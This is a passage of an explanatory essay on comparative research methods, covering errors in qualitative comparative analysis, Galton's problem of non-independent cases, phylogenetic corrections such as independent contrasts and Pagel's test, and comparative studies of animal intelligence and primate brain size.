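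Errors in the records are a serious problem even in large samples. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, simulated hundreds of thousands of data sets, each with five yes-or-no variables and 20 to 300 cases, and measured the share of false causal claims in QCA's parsimonious solutions. With 300 cases, one wrong record and a consistency threshold of 1, about 38% of the claims were false. With three wrong records, more than 70% were false. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 helped in large samples, but with 50 cases and one error, about 20% of the claims were still false.

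QCA typically needed more than 300 cases to find all the causes when some combinations were more common than others, as they usually are. Half of the 199 published studies that Arel-Bundock checked had fewer than 63 cases. A researcher can therefore have few cases and many empty rows, or many cases and probably some errors, which is the double bind in the paper's title.

More recent work has focused on how to measure such failures. Baumgartner and Falk argued in 2024 that Arel-Bundock's measure counts too many errors, and that no existing measure suits causal chains, in which one condition causes another that causes the outcome. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, criticises consistency and coverage, the standard measures of fit, because they do not reflect all the relevant evidence. With yes-or-no data, for instance, neither depends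 on cases that lack both the condition and the outcome. De Souter warns that the risk of a wrong or incomplete model is greatest when the data are noisy and some combinations are missing.

### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner designed *coincidence analysis* to find the shortest answer without assuming what would have happened in unobserved cases. It removes one condition at a time from a sufficient combination and checks whether any observed case contradicts what is left. To test AB, the shopkeepers first drop B and look for a town that had a supermarket but kept its shops. They find none, so they leave B out. They then try dropping A instead and look for a small town that kept its shops. Town C did, so they keep A. The answer is A, as before, but the shopkeepers didn't have to assume what would happen in a larger town with a supermarket.

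The method can also treat any factor as an outcome. In the invented world of schools and unions, it recovered the causes of both education and strong left parties. Its results sometimes differ from QCA's. On Glaesser's reduced data, for example, it returned only one condition, a higher recommendation.

Baumgartner reasons that causes limit which combinations can occur, so a missing combination is itself evidence. This works if the data include every combination that could have occurred, as they did in the invented world. The shopkeepers cannot be sure of this, because they looked at only four towns and may have missed one that had a supermarket and kept its shops. Coincidence analysis therefore replaces assumptions about each empty row with an assumption about the data as a whole. Baumgartner accepts that incomplete data can produce mistakes, and expects later studies to correct them.

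According to *Pseudo-counterfactual analysis*, a chapter on the software package QCA, the current version makes almost no use of the empty rows in its calculations and still produces exactly the same solutions. But whichever algorithm produced the answer A, shopkeepers who apply it to Town E are still predicting the outcome of a combination nobody has seen.

### Predicting a case with a new combination

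A forecast about a new combination of conditions always fills an empty row of the truth table, one with no historical cases. Historians sometimes do this openly. Ragin and Sonnett recount that the sociologist Barrington Moore asked readers to imagine a United States in which the South had won the Civil War, to support the argument that democracy requires a revolutionary break with the past. How convincing we find this example depends on what we already think about slavery, landowners and democracy.

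The shopkeepers also need a theory of how supermarkets harm other shops. Suppose the shops in a town centre need 5,000 regular customers between them, and a supermarket takes 60% of the town's trade. If Towns A and B each had 10,000 people, their centres were left with 4,000 customers, which was too few. If Town E has 30,000, its centre will keep 12,000 and most of its shops should survive. According to this theory, a town's size matters, and the shopkeepers can work out how large is large enough, which they cannot do from the truth table.

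The shopkeepers can check parts of the theory without finding another town like their own. The accounts of shops in Towns A and B would show how much trade the supermarket took, and the shops that remained in Town C would show how few customers a centre needs to survive. The shopkeepers would still need to ask whether anything new happens in a larger town, such as a second supermarket opening. People who forecast the effects of AI from precedents face the same task wherever AI combines conditions that no precedent combined.

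If the shopkeepers can't settle on a theory, they can follow Glaesser's advice to try several sets of assumptions, including some that contradict their own. They would then report that Town E should keep its shops if supermarkets threaten shops only in towns with fewer than a certain number of customers, and lose them if supermarkets take nearly all of a town's trade whatever its size.

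## Cases that influence one another

The shopkeepers counted Towns A and B as two pieces of evidence against the supermarket. Suppose one family owned most of the shops in both towns, lost its savings when its Town A shops failed, and then had to close its shops in Town B. It would have closed them even without a supermarket in Town B. The table would look the same, but Town B would add almost nothing to what the shopkeepers had learned from Town A. Town B's likelihood ratio in the earlier Bayesian calculation should have been close to 1 instead of 1.6.

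### Tylor's customs and Galton's question

Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*, after an exchange at the Anthropological Institute in London. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among about 350 peoples, published the next year as *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*. Tylor looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would explain, which he called adhesions.

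One custom, found in some form among 66 peoples around the world, was avoidance between in-laws. They might be forbidden to look at or speak to each other, or even to say each other's names. Another, found among just over thirty peoples, was naming parents after their child. The Bechuana of southern Africa, for instance, called the missionary Robert Moffat Ra-Mary, "father of Mary". Tylor estimated that about four peoples would by chance both name parents this way and have husbands avoid their wives' relatives, but he found fourteen. He also found 22 peoples that had the naming custom and in which husbands lived among their wives' families, when he expected eleven. He concluded that such customs depended on causes at work among all mankind.

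The statistician Francis Galton, then the Institute's president, asked how many of these peoples were independent cases. He argued that if they had taken their customs from a common source, the later instances were "duplicate copies" of the original (quoted in Bromham and colleagues, 2018, *Parasites and politics*).

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether the cases are independent. Suppose thirty peoples name parents after children, and each has a 4 in 30 chance of also practising avoidance. If the peoples are independent, fourteen or more would have both customs by chance only about once in 100,000 tries. Now suppose the thirty descend from six ancestral peoples, each with five descendants that kept all its customs. Fourteen peoples with both customs then correspond to about three of the six ancestors, and three or more ancestors would have both by chance about once in 29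 tries.

Tylor could still have been right, but he needed another kind of evidence, and he had a little. He thought that avoidance began where husbands lived with their wives' families. Husbands in Australia practised avoidance but took their wives home with them, so he guessed that they had lived with their wives' families until recently. He found that Kurnai hunters in Gippsland had to give certain parts of their game to their wives' parents, and he asked Alfred Howitt, the leading authority on Australian peoples, to investigate. Howitt sent an account of men who joined their wives' groups. A successful prediction is better evidence than another case in the table, but this account came from Queensland, more than a thousand kilometres from the Kurnai.

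### How cases come to depend on one another

A society that happens to have two unconnected customs can pass both to its descendants. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which are 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar customs because both inherited them from one Polynesian population. Colonies can inherit in the same way. Someone who compared Mexico, Peru and Argentina would find Catholicism together with Spanish legal traditions in all three, because one empire brought both.

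Neighbours also borrow from each other. If traders carry a religion and a style of building to the same villages, the two will be correlated although neither causes the other. Even customs that spread separately can match by chance, because each ends up covering a whole region, and two large regions are more likely to coincide, or not to overlap at all, than two sets of as many scattered villages. Roberts and Winters (2013), in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, warn that two independent traits are likely to show a much stronger correlation if they spread geographically than if they change at random.

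People also imitate distant societies that have succeeded, and they often copy more than they need. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, other countries copied its military organisation, and some, including Chile, also copied its spiked helmet. A researcher comparing those armies might find a correlation between spiked helmets and good staff work simply because the armies had copied both from Prussia.

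One outside power or event can act on many countries at once. In 1989 Communist governments fell in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. All six countries had one-party rule and state-owned industry, so the method of agreement would keep both as possible causes. But all six had acquired these institutions under Soviet domination, and their governments lost the prospect of rescue by Soviet troops at about the same time. That loss alone might have brought them down, even if state ownership played no part. Protesters in each country also knew what had just happened in neighboring countries.

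### Revolutions that learned from revolutions

Skocpol's cases depend on one another in several of these ways. The Bolsheviks had studied the French Revolution, as Sewell pointed out. The Communist International, run from Moscow, helped found the Chinese Communist Party in 1921 and sent it advisers. If a researcher proposes that a disciplined revolutionary party helps a revolution succeed, Russia and China are therefore not independent evidence for the claim. Even the failed German revolution, one of the contrast cases, began within weeks of the February 1848 rising in Paris, after news of it had crossed the border.

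Her closest match, Russia in 1905 and in 1917, is also the most dependent pair. Workers formed soviets, or councils, in 1905 and revived them in 1917. Most-similar designs generally have this problem, because researchers looking for two cases that are alike in almost every way often choose neighbours, or one country at two dates, and these are the cases most likely to have influenced each other.

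### What ten linked cases are worth

Statisticians describe the loss of evidence with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. If every pair among n cases has the same correlation ρ (0 for unrelated cases, 1 for exact copies), then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary from sample to sample. For n independent cases, each with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of cases multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so when ρ is positive, the average is only as precise as one from fewer independent cases.

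Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent cases (10/5.5). A hundred such cases count as fewer than two, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, Tylor's 350 peoples would count as fewer than ten.

Real cases usually form groups, so the loss is smaller. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) published a question from Jon Baron about a study that correlated inequality with gender gaps in mathematics across 35 nations. Baron worried that the nations fell into distinct groups, such as a large northern European one. Suppose there were seven groups of five nations, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups. The 35 nations would count as 35/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 12, independent nations.

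These figures apply to averages and rates, such as the share of defeated countries that have revolutions. A correlation between a condition and an outcome is most likely to be spurious when *both* cluster. If revolutions spread from country to country but droughts strike at random, a correlation between them is much less likely to be a geographic coincidence.

### Choosing societies far apart

Anthropologists first tried to solve the problem by choosing cases that had little to do with one another. In *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem* (1961), Raoul Naroll examined societies along two overland routes by which customs could have spread. He used the distances between societies of the same type to remove repetitions, then tested whether social stratification was correlated with political complexity. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White compiled the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list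 of 186 cultures chosen to avoid closely related ones.

The sample reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Murdock and White found that similar societies still formed patches of three to ten, depending on the trait. By a crude rule of thumb, the 186 cultures were equivalent to about 58 to 107 independent ones. Spacing the cases out also leaves fewer of them, which makes real relationships harder to detect. And it discards some of the most useful comparisons, such as between two related peoples where only one gave up a custom.

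Linguists have the same difficulty. In an example from *Computational Typology* (2025), languages with more speakers appear to have more distinct sounds, but this could partly reflect shared ancestry or contact. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), anthropologists, biologists and linguists all began by trying to draw balanced samples, but biologists switched earlier to corrections that use a family tree.

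### Modelling closeness

The main alternative keeps all the cases and estimates how similar linked ones would be anyway. For country i, a simple version is

outcomeᵢ = a + b × conditionᵢ + uᵢ + errorᵢ

The term uᵢ allows for everything country i shares with those close to it, so the model gives close countries similar values of u. The researcher wants to estimate b, the association between condition and outcome that remains after this adjustment.

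In an online tutorial, Claessens applies this to 36 countries, using simulated data in which the condition has no effect on the outcome. Sweden and Finland have nearly the same values for both variables, and Australia and New Zealand are close together in a far corner of the graph. The raw correlation is 0.48, and a simple regression gives a range of 0.21 to 0.87 for b. When the model allows for distance, the range is −0.13 to 0.74, which is compatible with no association.

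To find out how often researchers take such precautions, Claessens and colleagues reviewed the 100 most-cited papers (by citations per year) that compared nations on economic development or cultural values. These papers contained 4,308 analyses. At least one analysis allowed for links between nations in 42% of the papers on development but only 8% of those on values. Among individual analyses, the estimates were 5% and 1%. The precaution had not become more common over time, and papers in prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to take it.

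The team then tested the usual precautions on simulated data for 236 nations. The condition again had no effect on the outcome, so a sound method should have reported an association only 5% of the time. The table gives the results when geographical closeness accounted for 80% of the variation in both the condition and the outcome.

| Precaution | False associations |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Controlling for latitude, longitude or language family | over 50% |
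| Widening the margin of error to allow for distance | at least 40% |
| Comparing countries only within continents | 35% |
| Modelling distance, as in the equation above | 23% |
| Controlling for the condition's average within 2,000 km | 6% |

The last method nearly removed the false associations but missed too many real ones. Modelling distance missed fewer. When the simulated similarity came from related languages instead of geography, analyses with no precaution produced false associations 36% of the time, and only modelling how closely the languages were related removed the problem.

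Finally, the team reanalysed twelve published correlations, including those between natural disasters and economic growth, the plough and women's employment, and disease and collectivism. After the correction, six of the twelve became compatible with no association, four about development and two about values. Some of the others shrank. Earlier checks had given similar results. Morgan Kelly re-ran 25 studies that explained modern economies by distant history, and over half of the relationships weakened. Bromham and colleagues found that many reported links between disease and political institutions did not hold up.

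Claessens and colleagues don't say that the six claims are false. They mostly tested the first, simplest correlation in each paper, and the original researchers often had further evidence.

### The dispute over the correction

Wolfer and Koplenig (2024), in *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, objected that the comparison of methods was unfair. Claessens and colleagues had generated the data from a table of how close the nations were, then given that table only to their preferred models. Without that advantage, those models did no better than most of the others.

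*Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* replies that the common precautions fail whether or not anyone has a better one, and that a model should match the way the similarities arose. Both points seem right, but outside a simulation researchers don't have the true table, and using a wrong one can leave much of the problem in place.

Plamen Akaliyski argued in a commentary that researchers shouldn't correct for closeness by default, because some corrections create bias. The team replied that he had overstated the concerns. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) has since developed the argument with simulations. Depending on what causes what, a correction can remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce bias. Suppose malaria keeps countries poor. Malarial countries are mostly close to each other, so a model that corrects for closeness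 may attribute much of their shared poverty to closeness and leave the effect of malaria too uncertain to detect. When a published correlation disappears after correction, it may have been spurious, or the correction may have hidden a real effect.

Distance and language miss some kinds of influence. Claessens and colleagues left out colonial history, the world economy and modern flows of people and information. These measures would also barely capture the French Revolution's influence on the Bolsheviks, since Paris and Moscow are 2,500 kilometres apart and French and Russian are only distantly related. A researcher comparing eight revolutions also has far too few cases to estimate how similarity declines with distance.

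### Tracing who copied what

With so few cases, the researcher has to study how the cases influenced one another. In 2003 Andrey Korotayev and Victor de Munck suggested the term "Galton's asset", because the spread of a custom is also evidence. Studying influence among revolutions means finding out what later revolutionaries and their opponents knew about earlier revolutions, and what they did differently as a result.

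Often only part of a case is copied from another. News from Paris helped to start the German revolution of 1848, so Germany and France are poor evidence that similar local conditions set off revolutions in both. But the Prussian king kept his army's loyalty, while the French king lost his capital within three days. The German case is therefore still some evidence about why revolutions fail once they have begun.

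Imitation can even help to separate causes, because it spreads a condition to places that would not otherwise have developed it. After Fidel Castro's victory in Cuba in 1959, small groups in many Latin American countries took up rural guerrilla war. Nearly all who tried it in the 1960s failed, including Che Guevara, whom the Bolivian army captured and killed in 1967. Their failures are good evidence that the guerrilla method was not sufficient by itself, but weaker evidence about which other conditions mattered in Cuba, because governments had also learned from Castro's victory. American instructors had trained the Bolivian soldiers who caught Guevara, whereas Castro had faced an army that did not expect him to win.

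## How biologists correct for shared ancestry

Biologists who compare species have the same problem as anthropologists who compare peoples, because related species inherit many traits from a common ancestor. But biologists often have a *phylogeny*, a family tree that shows which species split from which and how long ago. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) worked out how to use the tree to find independent comparisons among related species.

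### Forty species and one split

Felsenstein imagined an ancestral species that split in two long ago, with each branch later producing 20 closely related species. Two traits, X and Y, changed at random, and neither affected the other. On a graph of Y against X, the 40 species seemed to follow a line, and an ordinary regression gave a statistically significant slope.

Plotting the two groups with different symbols shows that X and Y are unrelated within each group. The overall relationship appears only because the groups have different averages, and a straight line fits any two points. Felsenstein judged that the 40 species provided about as much evidence as three independent ones.

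Choosing species at random doesn't make them independent. If two species each leave 100 nearly identical descendants, a researcher who samples 50 of the 200 still has only about two independent cases. The problem goes away if traits adapt to the current environment so quickly that ancestry no longer affects them, but Felsenstein doubted that this happens often.

### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein solved this by comparing differences between species instead of the species themselves. Two sister species, A and B, were one species until they split, so any difference between them arose afterwards. The difference between another pair, C and D, arose on other branches of the tree, so it is separate evidence.

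He assumed that traits change by *Brownian motion*, a random walk in which increases and decreases are equally likely. The variance of the change along a branch is proportional to the branch's length, v. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Take two sister species, i and j, and subtract one trait value from the other.
2. Divide the difference by √(vᵢ + vⱼ), because species that have been apart for longer tend to differ more. The result is a *contrast*.
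3. Replace the pair with their ancestor, and give it the value (xᵢ/vᵢ + xⱼ/vⱼ) / (1/vᵢ + 1/vⱼ). This is an average that gives more weight to the species on the shorter branch.
4. Lengthen the branch leading to the ancestor by vᵢvⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ). The ancestor's value is only an estimate, and the error in it has the same effect as some extra evolution.

Each round removes one species from the tree and produces one contrast for each trait, so n species give n − 1 contrasts.

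Four species are enough to see the effect. In a set of lecture slides, Lewis (2024), in *Independent Contrasts*, gives them these values:

| Species | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | −96 |
| B | 32 | −92 |
| C | 19 | 140 |
| D | 17 | 146 |

If we treat the species as independent, the correlation between X and Y is −0.97, and one this strong would arise by chance only 3% of the time. Now suppose A and B are sister species, C and D are sister species, each species has a branch of length 2, and the branch leading to each pair has length 7. We estimate X and Y as 30 and −94 for the ancestor of A and B, and as 18 and 143 for the ancestor of C and D. We then lengthen each ancestor's branch from 7 to 7 + (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 8.

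| Comparison | Difference in X | Difference in Y | Summed branch lengths | Contrast in X | Contrast in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −4 | −4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| C minus D | 2 | −6 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Ancestor of A and B minus ancestor of C and D | 12 | −237 | 16 | 3 | −59.25 |

The correlation between contrasts is Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²), where x and y are the contrasts in the two traits. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages, because the sign of a contrast depends only on which species comes first in the subtraction. Here the correlation is −0.80. One at least this strong would arise by chance about 20% of the time, so the evidence for a relationship is weak. All of that evidence comes from the oldest split, where the product of the two contrasts is −177.75. The other two products are 4 and −3, so without the oldest split the relationship would be slightly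 positive.

### Regression on a tree

Biologists now more often use a *phylogenetic regression*, which includes the tree. Like the model that allowed for closeness between countries, it assumes that related cases have similar errors (the part of the outcome that the condition doesn't explain). For species, the similarity depends on how much history they shared before they split. For the four species in the example, the table of shared history is

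| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

A and B shared a branch of length 7 and then evolved separately for 2, while A and C shared no branch after the first split. The table of shared branch lengths, multiplied by the rate of evolution, is the covariance matrix of the regression's errors. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, showed that regression with this matrix is functionally identical to independent contrasts. In the example, both give a slope of −12.6, compared with −18.5 from ordinary regression. Regression with the matrix is more general because it can include several conditions at once and replace Brownian motion with another model of evolution.

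The biologist Mark Pagel added a number, λ (lambda), that multiplies every entry in the table except those on the diagonal. If λ is 0, close relatives are no more alike than distant ones, and the method becomes ordinary regression. If λ is 1, relatives are as alike as Brownian motion predicts. A computer finds the λ that makes the data most probable, and that value measures how closely a trait follows the family tree.

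A high λ doesn't mean that evolution couldn't change the trait. The anthropologist Ruth Mace makes a similar point about mammals' toes in her *Introduction to Part II* (2005) of a book on cultural evolution. Most mammals have kept their common ancestor's five digits on each limb, probably because five were useful. Grazing animals lost some of theirs when fewer worked better, so the number could change.

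As with nations, whether to correct depends on what causes what. In *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) imagine that large body size makes a bird species rarer and migration makes it more common. If becoming large also leads birds to migrate, ordinary regression correctly combines the direct effect of size with its effect through migration. If migration instead leads birds to become large, ordinary regression confuses the effect of size with that of migration, and phylogenetic regression is right. The two situations can produce the same data, so the researcher has to choose between them on other grounds.

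### Traits that are present or absent

Contrasts suit measurements such as body weight. For traits that a species either has or lacks, Pagel published a different test in 1994. Two such traits, X and Y, can occur in four combinations: neither, X only, Y only, or both. The test compares two models of how lineages move between these combinations:

- In the independent model, X appears at one rate and disappears at another, and so does Y. This makes four rates.
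- In the dependent model, the rates for each trait can change according to whether the other is present. This makes eight.

If the dependent model makes the species' observed traits much more probable, even allowing for its extra rates, this counts as evidence that the traits evolve together. The phytools blog's *R function for Pagel's 1994 correlation method* (2014) suggests that "dependence" might be a better word than "correlation" for what the test detects.

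Also in 1994, Mace and Pagel argued that anthropologists should use these methods to deal with Galton's problem, usually with a tree of languages in place of a tree of species. The methods count how often two customs arose together instead of how many cultures have both. Clare Holden and Mace later applied Pagel's test to cattle-keeping and descent among Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa, and the dependent model fitted significantly better. Peoples who took up cattle were more likely to switch from tracing descent through mothers to tracing it through fathers.

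Cultures also borrow from each other, which a family tree doesn't show. Mace, like Korotayev and de Munck, regards borrowing as useful evidence. But a simulation study listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography found that even a little borrowing can make independent contrasts unreliable.

### When each trait arose only once

Milk production and a particular set of middle ear bones are found in all mammals and no other animals. Both traits arose once, on the branch leading to mammals. Charles Darwin had warned against reading much into such matches, but Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that Pagel's test would find a highly significant association between the two traits. They found the same result when one trait arose once and the other was then gained and lost many times, but only within the group where the first had arisen.

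Uyeda and colleagues worked out why. Let t be the length of the branch where both traits arose, and T the total length of all the branches. If each trait arose exactly once, at a random point on the tree, then

probability that both arose on this branch, if independent = (t/T)²

probability that both arose on this branch, if they always change together = t/T

The second probability is T/t times the first. If the branch makes up one-fiftieth of the tree, the evidence favours dependence by 50 to 1. Suppose the researcher adds fish and lizards, which have neither trait, until the tree is twice as long. The ratio rises to 100 to 1, although nobody has found another origin of milk or of the ear bones.

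The calculation would make some sense if someone had picked the two traits blindly, because their arising on the same branch would then be a remarkable coincidence. But biologists often study traits because they already know the traits distinguish a group, which is similar to selecting cases on the outcome. And even if the match is no coincidence, we can't tell whether milk led to the ear bones, the ear bones led to milk, or something else about early mammals produced both.

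Independent contrasts have a similar weakness. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two groups of species in which one ancestor underwent a sudden large change in two unrelated traits. The larger the change, the more often the contrasts showed a significant relationship between the traits. Phylogenetic regression failed in the same way, and estimating λ didn't help, because the method was unreliable at both λ = 0 and λ = 1. In the four-species example, the contrast of −59.25 had this effect on a small scale.

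### Adding the rival explanation

Uyeda and colleagues recommend checking whether a single unusual event, unrelated to the proposed cause, could explain the pattern instead. They applied this test to a study of 22 lizard species, which had found that the proportion of fast muscle fibres depended on how lizards escape predators. Four of the species were horned lizards, which are unusual in many ways, and any of these differences might explain their muscles.

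The new analysis allowed for both an effect of escape behaviour and sudden changes wherever on the tree the data supported them. Escape behaviour still explained part of the variation, but the one well-supported sudden change was in the ancestor of the horned lizards. Uyeda and colleagues concluded that the original finding held up, but with less evidence behind it than there had seemed to be.

Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, developed a similar remedy for Pagel's test. They thought the test went wrong partly because its independent model assumes that each trait's rates of change are the same throughout the tree. Early mammals changed quickly and other lineages hardly at all, and only the dependent model can allow for such a difference. They therefore added a model in which an unobserved factor changes the rates for both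 traits, but neither trait affects the other.

They tested it on simulated trees of 100 species in which one group had both traits and the other species had neither, apart from a few exceptions with only one. When the exceptions were outside the group, the old comparison gave odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of dependence, and the new one only 2.4 to 1. When there were exceptions both inside and outside the group, the old comparison gave odds of 11 to 1 in favour of dependence, and the new one about 4.5 to 1 against it.

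When there were no exceptions, as with milk and ear bones, the new model still lost to the dependent one. A simplified version with fewer rates beat it, but the best model treated the two traits as a single trait. Nobody has seen an animal with only one of them, so two of the four combinations are empty, like logical remainders in a truth table. The data can't show how either trait would evolve without the other.

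### Counting origins

Biologists can also look for more independent origins of a trait. Felsenstein, crediting an unnamed student, suggested comparing pairs of close relatives from separate parts of the tree, such as two seals, two whales, two bats and two deer. This requires much less knowledge of the tree, but it discards at least half of the data. If six such pairs differ in both traits, the species with more of X might have more of Y in every pair. If the traits were unrelated, the chance of all six pairs showing the same pattern, whether positive or negative, would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. Adding more seals to the seal pair would not change that figure.

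*Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence* used pairs in this way to test whether body features occurred with particular behaviours in mygalomorph spiders, a group that includes tarantulas. The spiders could be paired in many ways, so the researchers tried 1,000 pairings and kept the least favourable result. They then fitted models like Pagel's only to the features that passed this test.

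Independent origins can still share an outside cause. Felsenstein noted that cold weather might favour animals that are both large and dark. If six lineages moved into cold country and each became larger and darker, a biologist would count six independent origins of the combination, even if size had no effect on colour. To test whether size affects colour, the biologist would need lineages that became larger without moving somewhere colder.

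## What the repeated evolution of intelligence shows

Crows, elephants and octopuses can all use tools, although their last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal. In *convergent evolution*, separate lineages evolve a similar trait, which gives biologists a natural version of the method of agreement. They can compare distantly related clever animals and look for what else those animals have in common.

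The table lists the usual cases. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives most of the dates and many of the abilities.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans (years ago) | Some abilities | Lasting groups or pairs | Long life | Varied or hard-to-reach food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6 million | making tools, planning | yes | yes | yes |
| Elephants | 100 million | using tools, judging numbers, recognising themselves in mirrors | yes | yes | yes |
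| Dolphins and other toothed whales | about 100 million | imitation, recognising themselves in mirrors | yes | yes | yes |
| Crows and ravens | 300 million | making tools, deceiving rivals about hidden food | yes | yes | yes |
| Parrots | 300 million | waiting for a better reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million | using tools, memory, visual signals | no | no | yes |

The octopus is the only case in the table that doesn't fit two popular explanations of intelligence. One is that animals became intelligent to deal with companions and rivals. The other is that a large brain benefits only long-lived animals, which have time to use what they learn. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two. A mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young can't learn from her. By the method of agreement, neither a social life nor a long life is necessary for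 intelligence.

This conclusion depends on how we define the outcome. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in, but nobody has seen one make a tool like Betty's. If intelligence has to include making tools, the octopus no longer belongs in the table, and neither explanation is ruled out.

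Octopuses may have evolved intelligence for different reasons than apes and crows did. Piero Amodio and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the ancestors of octopuses lost their shells, which exposed them to predators and favoured flexible behaviour. Social life could still have driven the evolution of intelligence in apes and crows.

Hard-to-reach food is the only listed condition that all six groups share, but the table includes only animals chosen for being clever. Starfish also pry open shellfish, and they have no brain, so hard-to-reach food is not sufficient for intelligence to evolve. To learn whether it helps, biologists need to compare clever species with less clever ones.

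### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes two tests that Evan MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species in 2014. In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, watched someone move it, and then had to avoid searching the old place. In the other, it learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenters then used a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching around the side instead of straight at the food.

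Species with larger brains did better on tests of inhibitory control, and absolute brain size mattered rather than size relative to the body. According to *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, species with more varied diets also did better, particularly among primates, while group size made little difference.

The sample contained very few birds, however. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that when other researchers gave the cylinder test to more birds, these species matched great apes despite their much smaller brains. Neuron count may be a better measure than brain size. *Bird brains* describes a count in which songbird and parrot brains had about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size.

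It is also unclear what the tests measure. Parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward to get a larger one later, yet they did badly on the cylinder task, so *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* questioned the task. Pheasants also did badly, despite their broad diets.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the first test and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. That would mean this kind of self-control is specific to one group rather than a case of convergence. But the result for birds is based on three species, too few to tell whether birds in general lack the ability.

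### Diet or group size?

Most large comparisons use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, because measuring a skull is easier than testing an animal. For about twenty years, the leading explanation of primates' large brains was the *social brain hypothesis*, which holds that large brains evolved to keep track of relationships in complex groups. Robin Dunbar found in 1992 that primates in larger groups had a relatively larger neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain.

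Alex DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that she became suspicious of the hypothesis as a doctoral student. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another had found them in species where several males and females live and mate together. Both studies claimed to support the hypothesis, because each assumed that the species it found to have the largest brains also had the more complex societies.

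DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species, at least three times as many as earlier studies. They controlled for body size and shared ancestry, and left out humans because human brains are exceptionally large. Diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. KPBS (2017) reported that fruit-eaters had 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters.

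Two explanations predict the correlation between eating fruit and having a large brain. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and eating it may require more intelligence. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so it may only supply the energy for a large brain that evolved for some other reason, such as social life.

### How the answer changes with the data

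Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, tested whether such findings hold when the behavioural data change. They analysed two collections of records on primate behaviour, using the same brain measurements and statistical methods for both. They examined five conditions: group size, the size of the area a species ranges over, whether it eats mainly leaves, whether it is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground. The table shows which were significantly associated with brain size.

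| Species compared | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| All species in each collection | range, daytime activity | range |
| The same species in both | diet | range |
| Different species in each | diet | none |

The second row is the most worrying, because only the records of behaviour differed. Some of the variation comes from the animals themselves. In a single population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 members, and estimates of the area that baboons cover vary about a hundredfold. Researchers who give each species a single number have to choose a value within these ranges.

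Group size clearly mattered only when Powell and colleagues restricted the analysis to the species in a 1981 set of brain measurements, which had provided much of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis. Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in the first collection and 73% in the second, and adding all five conditions raised these figures only to 80% and 75%.

The dispute has continued. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found that diet and social life both play a role. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that the two sides had often measured different things. Social life tended to go with absolute brain size and the size of the neocortex, while diet and length of life went with brain size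 relative to the body. If so, "large brain" covers two outcomes, which may have different causes.

Evidence from other mammals doesn't settle the matter. One study had linked large brains to social life in carnivores, but *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that the link disappeared when researchers removed the dog family from the data. Bears and the weasel family have relatively large brains and live mostly alone. *Why big brains?* examined both primates and carnivores and concluded that a long life helps to compensate for the demands of growing a large brain. On that account, long life need not be the reason large brains evolved, which may be why the octopus could evolve a large brain despite its short life.

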